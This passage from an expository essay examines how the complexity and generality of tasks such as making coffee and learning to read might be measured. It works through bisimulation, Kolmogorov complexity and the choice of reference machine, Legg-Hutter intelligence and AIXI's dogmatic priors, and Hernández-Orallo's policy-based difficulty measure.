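We could instead count only the differences that affect success. Computer scientists call this state abstraction. They sort the states of a model into groups and treat each group as a single state. In a strict version called bisimulation, two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ can share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} T(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

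Here $R$ is the reward and $T$ is the transition rule, as in a POMDP. Two states can share a group only if each action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to any given group from either one. The measure is the smallest number of groups that meets this condition.

Suppose a kitchen contains a kettle that is full or empty, a clock that shows one of 720 times, and a cat asleep in one of five places. That makes $2 \times 720 \times 5 = 7{,}200$ states, and each looks different on camera. The robot can fill the kettle or switch it on. It scores 1 for switching on a full kettle and 0 for anything else, and a full kettle stays full. The clock advances one minute after each action, and the cat stays where it is. If neither the clock nor the cat affects the kettle, the 7,200 states fall into only two groups, "full" and "empty".

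Now suppose that one of the cat's five places is the sink, and that the robot can't fill the kettle while the cat is in it. Where the cat is now matters if the kettle is empty, but not if it's full, because a full kettle doesn't need filling. The situations now fall into three groups: the kettle is full, the kettle is empty and the cat is in the sink, or the kettle is empty and the cat is somewhere else.

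Counting groups deals with both noise and resolution. If we added a second hand to the clock, a television showing static, or a sharper camera, there would still be three groups. But we couldn't have learned from the pixels alone that there are three groups instead of two. We had to know what happens when the robot tries to fill a kettle at a sink with a cat in it, which is part of the transition rule. So we can count the groups only if we already have a model of the world, which counting pixels was supposed to make unnecessary.

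The same is true of reading. In the ice cream story, changing the typeface doesn't affect why the girl cried, but moving the wall into deep shade on a cold day probably does. A reader has to know what melts ice cream to tell which change matters.

Exact bisimulation is also too strict for a real kitchen. A kettle with an extra spoonful of water takes slightly longer to boil, so if time affects the score, nearly every amount of water needs its own group. Modellers can ignore small differences, but they have to choose how small a difference to ignore. Even with a perfect model, the number of groups would not measure generality. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is a narrow task, but it has at least $9 \times 10^{19}$ different answers, and a model of it has to put cases with different answers in different groups.

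### Measuring the solver instead

Pereyda and Holder (2022), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, looked at the size of the solver instead of the size of the input. For each level of performance $V$ in a domain $\mu$, their term for an AI benchmark, they take the smallest policy that reaches it, and they add up the sizes over all levels:

$$\text{Complexity}(\mu) = \int_{V_{\min}}^{V_{\max}} \text{MDL}(\pi_{\min}^{V,\mu})\, dV$$

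MDL is the minimal description length of the policy. Hernández-Orallo's measure uses the shortest policy at one chosen tolerance. Pereyda and Holder saw no good reason to prefer one level of performance, so they use the area under the curve across all performance levels.

They had no way to find the smallest policies directly, so they trained many neural networks of random sizes, giving each the same amount of training. They then fitted a straight line relating size to score and used the area under it as an estimate. Finally, they scaled the estimates to add up to 1 across all the domains.

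Four of the five domains were collections of small greyscale pictures to sort into classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The fifth was the cart-pole problem. To turn it into a classification task too, Pereyda and Holder ran a trained agent and labelled each situation with the action the agent chose.

CIFAR-100 measured as the most complex task and cart-pole as the least, as expected. In further tests, the measure rose with the number of classes taken from CIFAR-100. It also rose when two clusters of points overlapped more, which makes them harder to tell apart, and when each push on the cart was stronger, which makes over-correcting easier.

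Pereyda and Holder also compared their results with an estimate of each domain's entropy, which combined the entropy of small neighbourhoods of pixels with the bits needed to name the class. The two agreed to within the margin of error, but this supports their measure less than it seems to. They report adding 3.32 bits per picture for CIFAR-100, which is the figure for 10 classes, when its 100 classes need 6.64. More importantly, entropy overstates the complexity of noise, and none of the five domains was designed to test that. If the two measures had disagreed about a collection full of static, that would have favoured Pereyda and Holder's.

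They also checked whether the choice of network mattered by comparing each network's scores on the five domains with the measured complexities. The cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions, never fell below 0.88. But lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. For example, five equal numbers have a similarity of about 0.90 with the numbers from 1 to 5.

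The measure is also only relative, as Pereyda and Holder acknowledge, so adding a sixth domain would change the figures for the other five. They propose building an absolute scale from a large set of domains. They consider a measure of complexity necessary for evaluating AI systems, along with a measure of how similar domains are and a universal measure of performance. Without a common scale of performance, the area depends on the scoring. For example, marking a domain out of 100 instead of out of 1 makes its area 100 times larger.

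The method would be hard to apply to making coffee. Turning cart-pole into labelled pictures removed much of what makes it a control problem, because the network never has to deal with the results of its own pushes. Doing the same for the coffee test would also require a robot that could already make coffee, to supply the labels.

### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

Changing a puzzle's encoding doesn't change the puzzle, but it can make a large difference to how well a particular machine solves it. Several groups have tested this by giving AI models the same problems as text and as images. Zhang and colleagues and Rodríguez Salgado used grid puzzles. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used chess positions, molecules, music and networks of connected points, which all have a standard written notation and a standard kind of picture. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low,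 2026) turned written questions into pictures of the same text. Sun and colleagues did this too, and also used pages from real scientific papers.

| Source | Problems | Model | Correct from text (%) | Correct from pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sokoban | GPT-6.1 | 66.2 | 61.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mazes | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.7 | 97.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mazes | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 48.9 | 13.8 |
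| Rodríguez Salgado | Mazes | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 31 |
| Tang and colleagues | Chess, chemistry, music, networks | GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 |
| Lau and colleagues | Graduate-level science | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | Questions about scientific papers | GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 77.3 |

On Zhang and colleagues' mazes, scores with text and with pictures differed by about 1 point for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, and 35 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much weaker open model. Both models got the same mazes, so the difference between these gaps has to come from the models. Qwen mainly had trouble counting rows and columns. It solved 13.8 per cent of the mazes from the original pictures and 38.7 per cent when Zhang and colleagues printed row and column numbers along the edges, so adding to the picture made the mazes easier. After further training of only the part of the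 model that processes images, Qwen solved 67.1 per cent from pictures without the numbers, more than from text.

Claude Opus 4.7 also seems to have had trouble mainly with reading the mazes. Rodríguez Salgado found that the models generally wrote the picture out as a grid of text and then searched the grid step by step. An earlier version, Opus 4.6, wrote out one 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10, so it searched the wrong grid.

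Misreading doesn't explain every gap. Lau and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 500 mathematics problems as pictures, and it got 144 wrong in one run. When asked to copy out the text, it had transcribed 133 of those 144 correctly. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the question came as a picture, and often skipped the working. They also found that changing only the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, and that imitation handwriting lowered it the most.

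Text isn't always the easier form, as the scientific papers in the table show. *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which models had to decide whether two knots had the same code. Two versions of Claude were right about 90 per cent of the time when given drawings of the knots, but did no better than chance when given the codes. Something similar may apply to ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) points out that a symmetry is obvious in a coloured grid but tedious to work out from a list of coordinates. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the puzzles as pictures and solved 60.4 per cent of the first version of ARC with a model trained only on ARC data.

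Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason why encoding can matter even when no information is lost. If we send a picture as one long line of bits, every pixel is still there, but the learner has to work out which pixels were above and below each other. This extra work is unrelated to what the picture shows.

One could therefore make the encoding part of the task, as Belenchia does with the level of detail. The reading test would then be at least two tasks, one with characters and one with scanned pages, and each might compare differently with making coffee. A machine that receives only characters can't take the picture-book part of the test, which limits the choice of encoding a little.

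## How can the choice of computational model favour one kind of task?

The Kolmogorov complexity of the robot's video is the length of the shortest program that outputs the video on a given machine. Unlike the video's compressed size, it doesn't depend on the compressor, but the choice of machine can still determine whether making coffee or learning to read is measured as the larger task.

### The shortest program

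The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits $x$ is

$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine, the computer or programming language we write the programs for. It has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer if given the right instructions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program with a loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no short program that prints it, because there are far more long strings than short programs.

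No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, including some that are still running and may still print the string. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. We can get upper limits by finding shorter programs, but we usually can't know whether we have found the shortest.

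The string can be a program, such as one that simulates a kitchen or controls a robot. We could therefore use program length to measure either a task's environment or, as Hernández-Orallo does, the policy that solves the task. Both measurements require a reference machine.

### Weighting environments by their complexity

Legg and Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity to define the intelligence of a system $\pi$:

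$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum runs over the set $E$ of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the system's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.

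The sum needs weights because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the first four numbers just as well but gives 58 as the fifth. A system that expects simple patterns will do better on average in the sum, because simple environments count for more.

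The measure gives specialised systems a low score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn nearly full reward in the chess environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Real kitchens would hardly affect the score. If the shortest description of a kitchen took two million bits, making perfect coffee in it would add at most $2^{-2{,}000{,}000}$ to the score. The score depends almost entirely on environments much simpler than a kitchen or a classroom.

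$\Upsilon$ measures how general a system is. The sum also gives each environment a weight, but this weight does not measure how general the task is. A narrow task can have a long description, as the task of outputting a long fixed text did. Legg and Hutter give another example, a very complex environment that gives full reward whatever the system does. The coffee version would be a kitchen simulated down to the last coffee ground, with a householder who praises every robot, even one that does nothing. Legg and Hutter therefore stress that they weight environments by complexity, not by difficulty.

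A task with a short description can also be extremely general. For example, an environment could run random bits as a program on the reference machine and place the system in the resulting world. A short program can set this up, yet the world could be any that a computer can simulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat a system's intelligence as its expected reward in such a mixture of worlds, so one of the easiest tasks to describe in this theory also covers all the others.

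### Two machines and two rankings

The standard reason not to worry much about the reference machine is the invariance theorem. In the form that Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives it, for universal machines $U$ and $V$ and any string $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + K_U(V)$$

Here $K_U(V)$ is the length of the shortest set of instructions that makes $U$ behave like $V$. For the proof, we put these instructions in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ and run the result on $U$. The added length is a constant because it is the same for every $x$. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines, and they call Kolmogorov complexity "nearly independent" of the choice of machine. Researchers often then pick any universal machine and proceed, as *Law without law* (2017) does.

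But a constant can be large. Suppose one machine has built-in routines for calculating how objects fall, tip and pour, and another has a built-in English lexicon that covers what words mean and how they combine. The table gives made-up lengths for the two tasks in megabits (millions of bits). These could be the lengths of the shortest description of each task or of the shortest program that passes each test, since the theorem applies to both.

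| Machine | Coffee | Reading | Larger task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in physics | 2 | 9 | Reading |
| Built-in lexicon | 8 | 3 | Coffee |

On the physics machine, a coffee program can call the built-in routines to predict what a liquid will do. On the lexicon machine, the programmer has to write those routines out, which adds 6 megabits to the program. Reading programs are longer on the physics machine, because there the programmer has to write out the lexicon.

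Suppose either machine needs 7 megabits of instructions to imitate the other. Under the theorem, the length of the instructions for each task can then differ by up to 7 megabits between the machines. The difference is 6 megabits for both tasks, which is within that limit, but the tasks rank in opposite orders on the two machines.

The effect on Legg and Hutter's weights is much larger, because description lengths are exponents in those weights. If the figures are description lengths of environments, making coffee has $2^{7{,}000{,}000}$ times the weight of learning to read on the physics machine, and learning to read has $2^{5{,}000{,}000}$ times the weight of making coffee on the lexicon machine.

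Neither machine is especially strange. Programmers regularly choose between languages with different libraries, and a program that takes one line in one language may take a thousand in another. Evolution has arguably given people a library too, including routines for seeing and grasping.

### How large a gap is safe?

We can use the theorem to work out when a ranking can't flip. Call the physics machine $P$ and the lexicon machine $L$, and write $c$ for coffee and $r$ for reading. Suppose reading costs $g$ more than coffee on $P$. On $L$, reading could be cheaper than on $P$, but by no more than the cost of making $P$ imitate $L$:

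$$K_L(r) \ge K_P(r) - K_P(L)$$

Coffee could be more expensive on $L$ than on $P$, but by no more than the cost of making $L$ imitate $P$:

$$K_L(c) \le K_P(c) + K_L(P)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$K_L(r) - K_L(c) \ge g - \big(K_P(L) + K_L(P)\big)$$

So reading is certain to stay ahead only if the gap on $P$ is more than the combined length of the two translators, $7 + 7 = 14$ megabits. The actual gap was 7. With a gap of exactly 14, the two tasks could tie if coffee went from 2 to 9 and reading from 16 to 9.

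This is a worst case. A smaller gap may survive a change of machine, because the change often shortens both programs or lengthens both. If the new machine lacked a routine that both programs used, both would grow by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. Such shared changes are less likely for making coffee and learning to read, since a library that shortens one program may do little to shorten the other.

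The figure of 14 also applies only to these two machines. Müller shows how much the choice of machine can matter with a string $s$ that records a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for $s$ will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second machine prints $s$ if its input is "0". If the input starts with "1", it ignores that digit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is still universal, but its shortest program for $s$ is 1 bit long, and its shortest program for any other string is at most one bit longer than on the ordinary machine.

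Somebody could also build a universal machine that runs the shortest coffee-making program when the input is "0", so that the program for making coffee would be one bit long. Somebody else could do the same for reading. However large the gap between the two tasks' program lengths, some universal machine can therefore reverse it. To use the rule, we first have to say which machines we will consider.

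### Counting time as well

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A short program that tried every possible sequence of motor commands in a simulated kitchen might eventually find one that makes coffee, and it would count as simple even if the search took longer than the age of the universe. One could count computing steps instead, but the number of steps also depends on the machine.

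Suppose a program smooths a million-pixel picture by replacing each pixel with the average of the hundred or so around it. A machine that does one operation at a time needs $10^8$ steps, at 100 operations per pixel. But no pixel's result depends on another's, so a machine with enough processors can compute them all at once. It can also add up each group of 100 numbers in pairs, which leaves 50 numbers after one round, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. That takes 7 rounds, not counting the final division. The number of rounds is called the parallel depth.

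Suppose another program has to make 1,000 inferences, each of which depends on the one before. Extra processors don't help, because no inference can start until the previous one is finished.

| Job | Steps, one at a time | Steps, with enough processors |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing a million pixels | 100,000,000 | about 7 |
| 1,000 dependent inferences | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Smoothing the picture takes 100,000 times as long as the inferences on the sequential machine, but on the parallel one the inferences take about 140 times as long as the smoothing. Doing the first round of additions all at once would require about 50 million processors, though graphics chips already do thousands of such operations in parallel.

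Jobs with a lot of independent work look large on a sequential machine, and jobs with long chains of dependent steps look large on a parallel one. Making coffee and reading both involve some of each, although it is natural to associate processing pixels with coffee and making inferences with reading. A coffee-making robot has to fill the coffee machine before switching it on, and a reader that works from scanned pages has to process pixels.

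Leonid Levin combined program length and running time in a single measure:

$$Kt_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $t(p)$ is the number of steps the program takes. Doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one more bit of program. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin's measure in a practical test, because a computer can calculate it. Once we find a program with a total of, say, 40, we can ignore every program longer than 40 bits and stop any that runs for more than $2^{40}$ steps, so the search eventually ends, though it may be very slow.

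The choice of machine can still reverse which task scores higher under Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length. If the programs for the two tasks are equally long, only the logarithms affect the ranking. On a machine that performs one step at a time, smoothing the picture adds 26.6 bits and making the inferences adds 10. On a machine with enough parallel processors, smoothing the picture adds 2.8 bits and making the inferences still adds 10.

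Taking the logarithm makes these differences small, though. If the programs for coffee and reading are megabits long, a difference of 20 bits will hardly ever change their order. A program one megabit shorter than another would lose its advantage only if it ran about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as long. For large tasks, Levin's measure is nearly the same as program length in practice, and it has the same problem with built-in libraries.

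Levin's measure also has a weaker invariance theorem. Legg and Hutter point out that it holds only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time, meaning that the simulation takes at most some fixed multiple of the original time. The logarithm of the running time then increases by at most a constant. If one machine needed $t^2$ steps for what another did in $t$, the logarithm would double, and no constant could cover the difference for every program. A parallel machine whose number of processors grows with the size of the picture also breaks the condition, because the sequential machine falls further behind as the pictures get larger.

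### Is there a natural reference machine?

Most people would say Müller's ordinary machine is a better choice than the one that prints $s$ on request. If we could explain why mathematically, we might identify a natural machine, or at least a natural weighting of machines, and settle the comparison between making coffee and learning to read. Müller tried to do this in work published in 2010.

Müller's idea was based on the fact that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The odd machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single "1", but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one, because the instructions have to include $s$. He therefore imagined a random walk from machine to machine, in which a universal machine reads random bits one at a time. After each bit it is in effect a slightly different machine, because the bits it has already read affect what it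 does with the rest. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value in the long run, that value could serve as the machine's weight. Odd machines would get low weights because the walk would seldom reach them. One could then use these weights to average over all machines instead of choosing one.

Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs an endless series of machines, each of which is very likely to turn into the next. From the first machine, the chance of moving on to the second is 1/2. From the second to the third it is 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The chance of continuing along the series for ever is at least

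$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \cdots \approx 0.289$$

so more than a quarter of the time the walk goes off along the series and never returns. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus, because each machine in the series imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

The method works for some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set has a reset word, which makes it start behaving like one particular universal machine whenever the word appears in the input. The walk keeps returning to that machine, and the long-run shares exist. But somebody has to choose the word and the machine it leads back to, and different choices give different weights.

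Müller also argues that any other method would leave some arbitrariness, because we can always change which string stands for which thing. If we take a machine that favours coffee and swap the strings for coffee and reading in everything it prints, we get a machine that favours reading by the same amount. To rank the tasks, we would need a reason to prefer one machine that doesn't depend on the names. The argument seems convincing against a method that uses only mathematics, but it doesn't exclude a reason from outside mathematics, such as which machine is easier to build.

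Other researchers have had to assume that a neutral choice exists. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed tests that adapt to the system being tested and can stop at any time. They say that the tests measure general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments. Müller's result suggests that those machines would be difficult to identify.

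### When the system has to act

For some purposes, the choice of machine does little harm. Leike and Hutter mention a standard method for predicting a sequence of bits, which gives more weight to sequences with short programs. Changing the machine changes the limit on the method's number of mistakes only by a constant. A bad machine gives the method odd initial weights, but these are corrected as more bits arrive.

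A system that acts may never get that correction. A robot that expects something terrible to happen in the kitchen may stay in the hall and never find out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter showed how far this can go with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights all environments by their complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it has the highest possible intelligence score when the measure and AIXI use the same machine to set their weights.

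Leike and Hutter chose an arbitrary policy and built a machine around it. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, the reward drops to zero for good. While AIXI follows the policy, it can't tell this environment from a normal one, so it never learns whether departing from the policy would end the reward. As long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount, it won't take the risk. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. For example, the policy could be to stand in the hall. If that earned a little reward, AIXI would stand there, however much it could have earned by making coffee.

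Scores are just as easy to manipulate. Suppose AIXI's first action would be to knock on the door. Leike and Hutter's construction would give 99 per cent of the weight to an environment where knocking first leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever, and 1 per cent to the usual mixture of all environments. AIXI would then score at most 0.01, and any policy that starts differently would score at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

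These results are about systems, but they also matter for any attempt to compare tasks by the scores of the systems that do them. Suppose we had a formal model of the kitchen, gave it 99 per cent of the weight and spread the rest over all other environments. A coffee robot with an expected reward of 0.95 in the kitchen would score at least 0.94, while a reading machine that earned nothing there would score at most 0.01. If we gave the 99 per cent to the classroom instead, the reading machine would win by a similar margin. Both sets of weights are universal in the technical sense, because they give every environment some weight.

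One might try to exclude such machines by requiring that the machine and an agreed reference machine can imitate each other with few instructions. Leike and Hutter say this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest the requirement wouldn't exclude much. With a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 bits of instructions to imitate the normal one. In the other direction, the normal machine needs enough bits to describe itself, the policy and the threshold, which may be very few if the policy is "do nothing". An agent can therefore behave very differently on the two machines even when short translations in both directions keep program lengths close together.

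More exploration can help. Leike and Hutter mention an agent called BayesExp, whose average reward eventually approaches the best possible in any computable environment, whichever machine is chosen. But BayesExp has to try actions even when there is good reason to expect them to be very harmful or dangerous, so it would be a poor choice for controlling a robot in a stranger's house.

### Small machines and large gaps

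Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine can change which of two systems is more intelligent. They suggested using only small machines. One can measure the size of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by how many internal states and symbols it has. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent systems. They also thought the simple agents they had looked at would keep roughly the same order under any natural choice of machine.

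This answers the coffee example well. A machine with a few dozen states is too small to contain a physics engine, an English lexicon or Müller's million coin tosses. Small machines can probably also imitate each other with fairly short programs. If no two of them needed more than 10,000 bits in total to imitate each other, switching between them could not reverse a gap of more than 10,000 bits, and the gaps in the example were millions of bits.

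Using small machines could make the answer nearly independent of the machine, but we still wouldn't know which task was larger. Suppose it takes 7 megabits to write out each library on a small machine. The shortest coffee program is then at most $2 + 7 = 9$ megabits long, and the shortest reading program at most $3 + 7 = 10$. A better programmer might find a coffee program of 6 megabits or a reading program of 5, and since Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, we may never know how much shorter the programs could be.

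Using a small machine is also a choice. It means that all the knowledge a task requires, including how liquids pour and what words mean, counts as part of what the task demands. That is reasonable if we want to know what a task would demand of a system that starts with nothing. A company that already has a robot with good hands may be more interested in what else the robot would need to make coffee, and a machine with built-in physics is the better model for that. The size of a machine also depends on the notation, since a small Turing machine may be large in another model of computing.

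Another reply is to compare only things whose complexities are far apart. As Müller says, a fixed constant doesn't matter much if the strings are long enough. The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, uses a version of this idea. People or machines continue sequences of letters graded by Levin's measure of complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with "m", while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a complexity of 14 and continues with "d". Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which Legg and Hutter note makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine.

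The designer of a test can throw out sequences whose answers are too close, but we can't throw out coffee and reading, because they are the tasks we want to compare. We could make both tasks larger by describing a million homes and a million books. A constant of 7 megabits would then come to only 7 bits per home or book, and the choice of machine would hardly matter. But the answer would depend on how many homes we matched with each book, as it did with the robot's video.

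### Two claims to be independent of the choice

Some more recent measures come with stronger claims. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues describe their test for AI models as "human-agnostic" and say it doesn't depend on a particular set of problems, a particular observer or the underlying formal theories. The models have to predict how increasingly complex sequences continue, or write formulas and programs that reproduce them.

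Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate the complexity of a short sequence with methods based on running a very large number of small programs. A sequence counts as simple if many short programs produce it and complex if few do. These methods give a number even for sequences that are too short for ordinary compression to be much use. In one experiment, specialised forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple recursive pattern, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70 per cent of the time, and two others were right only about half the time.

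The method depends less on human opinion than a test made up of exam questions, since nobody has to judge how hard a sequence looks. But someone has to choose the machine that runs the small programs. On another machine, the same bits would mean different instructions, so some outputs would become more common and others rarer. For short sequences, the constant in the invariance theorem can be as large as the complexity itself, which is why Müller mentions AI as a field where the constants matter. If several simple machines gave nearly the same order, that would be good practical evidence that the choice does little harm for such sequences, although the order would still depend on which machines were chosen.

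Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that their approach extends beyond sequences to other types of data without loss of generality. But to apply it to making coffee, somebody would first have to choose how to encode the kitchen.

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) gives up program length altogether. Bennett thinks that Leike and Hutter's problem arises because AIXI's mind is separate from the world, with a machine interpreting between them. Bennett proposes describing the agent as part of the world in which it acts. The universe is then the only machine, so nobody has to choose another.

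Bennett replaces shortness with what he calls weakness. A ruleset describes how to complete a task, and it is weaker if one can complete more tasks with it. For example, the rules of chess are weaker than a memorised list of games, because the rules cover every game and the list covers only the games on it. When several rulesets fit the examples it has seen, Bennett's agent picks the weakest. Bennett proves that this maximises intelligence as the paper defines it, and reports experiments in which weakness worked better than short descriptions. He calls the measure "computable and objective".

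The measure seems to be computable, as claimed, given Bennett's assumption that a finite number of basic statements is enough to describe a task. One can then count what each ruleset covers. For realistic tasks the count may take far too long, and Bennett accepts that it would need shortcuts designed for the kind of task in question.

Whether a comparison of the two tasks' generality is objective depends on where the basic statements come from. Suppose one rule works for any kettle and another for any typeface. If the statements can distinguish 20 kettles but only 5 typefaces, the kettle rule covers more cases. Swapping those numbers makes the typeface rule cover more, even though the kettles and typefaces themselves haven't changed.

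Bennett answers that an agent's physical machinery fixes the statements, because they correspond to the circuits through which it senses and acts. This stops anyone from inventing statements at will, but it makes the result depend on the agent's body, as Belenchia's level of detail does. A robot with sensitive fingers and a poor camera would distinguish more kettles than typefaces, and a machine built to read scanned books would do the opposite.

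## Can tasks be ranked by what it takes to solve them?

We could ask what a machine needs to cope with a kitchen, instead of describing the kitchen itself. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) explains why the complexity of a problem and the complexity of its solution used to look like the same thing. In the C-test, the program that generates a sequence of letters is also the solution, so measuring one measures the other. The two can differ once a system has to act, because a very complicated environment can have a very simple policy that does well enough in it. Hernández-Orallo argues that a problem's difficulty depends on the complexity of the solution.

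### The work of finding a policy

His first measure of difficulty was the length of the shortest acceptable policy. A fuller version counts the work of finding a policy and checking that it works.

Imagine a search that knows nothing about coffee and tries out programs for the robot, starting with the shortest. There are about $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits, so finding one of that length means going through about that many candidates. Each runs for some number of steps $\mathbb{S}$. Because homes vary, it also has to run in some number of trials $\mathbb{B}$ before we can trust it. Multiplying the three gives the total work, and Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as its logarithm:

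$$\hbar(\mu) = \min_{\pi}\left[L(\pi) + \log_2 \mathbb{S}(\pi,\mu) + \log_2 \mathbb{B}(\pi,\mu)\right]$$

The minimum is over the acceptable policies $\pi$ for the task $\mu$. Without the number of trials, this would be Levin's measure applied to policies. If a perfect score is possible, the number of trials is roughly

$$\mathbb{B} = \frac{z^2\, \text{Var}}{\big(\mathbb{R} - (1-\epsilon)\big)^2}$$

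where $\mathbb{R}$ is the policy's average score, Var is the variance of its scores, $1-\epsilon$ is the pass mark, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the pass mark is 0.90. A robot that succeeds in 95 per cent of homes needs about 73 trials, but one that succeeds in 91 per cent needs about 3,150, because it is hard to tell a narrow pass from a narrow fail. In the logarithm, that is only the difference between about 6 bits and 12. As with running time in Levin's measure, a difference that small hardly matters if the programs are megabits long.

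Feedback can make a far bigger difference. Suppose a task has two parts, each of which needs a 20-bit program. If the robot can tell when it has got each part right, it can search for the programs separately, which takes about two million attempts. If it learns only whether the whole task succeeded, it may need about a trillion. The robot needs the same two programs in both cases, so the task is harder in the second case but no more general.

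A robot also doesn't have to search for a policy. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes searching from receiving the policy in a message, where difficulty is measured only by the policy's length, and from watching a demonstration, where it is measured by the number of steps needed to carry the policy out. Someone in the house could therefore make the coffee test much less difficult by making one cup while the robot watches.

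Hernández-Orallo wanted a different template partly because counting steps is awkward in a POMDP, where the system and the environment take turns. A robot waiting four minutes for coffee to drip would choose "do nothing" 24,000 times if the model has 100 turns per second, and 240,000 times if it has 1,000. His template lets both sides act at any time and gives the system an instruction to sleep until a set moment. The system uses no steps while it sleeps.

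He also objected to fixed, finite lists of actions and observations, since a translator or a reading machine may have to handle a text of any length. He objected to scoring a system by adding up the rewards it receives along the way, because a slow system in a maze may need many such rewards and still never find the exit. He accepted that one could modify the POMDP to handle these problems. His own template is better suited to tasks that involve waiting and talking, but someone would still have to describe the kitchen to apply it to making coffee.

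### One kitchen and any kitchen

Suppose the robot always works in the same kitchen, and somebody fills the coffee machine and puts the cup in the same place every morning. The robot can follow a fixed script without a camera: press the switch, wait four minutes, pick up the cup, and roll eleven feet to the sitting room. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point with division. If the only question a system will ever get is 1252/626, it can answer "2", and this policy is as short as the one for 6/3. The system needs to be able to divide only if it may get other questions.

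Now suppose the robot could be in any of several kitchens and can tell which one. If each script takes 20,000 bits, scripts for 100 kitchens take 2 million bits. If a program that works in any kitchen takes 9 million bits, the list of scripts is shorter for fewer than 450 kitchens, and the general program is shorter for more than 450. These figures are invented, and scripts for similar kitchens would share a lot, which would raise the threshold. Tolerating some failures raises it too. With 1,000 equally likely kitchens and a tolerance of 0.05, the robot needs scripts for only 950 of them.

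A new kitchen makes the task of making coffee broader when the policy that worked in earlier kitchens fails there and no small change fixes it. A kitchen that differs from an old one only in its wallpaper adds no breadth, like sums of the form $0+x$, because the old policy still works. Counting kinds of instances this way is better than sorting them by appearance, though it requires knowing the best policies.

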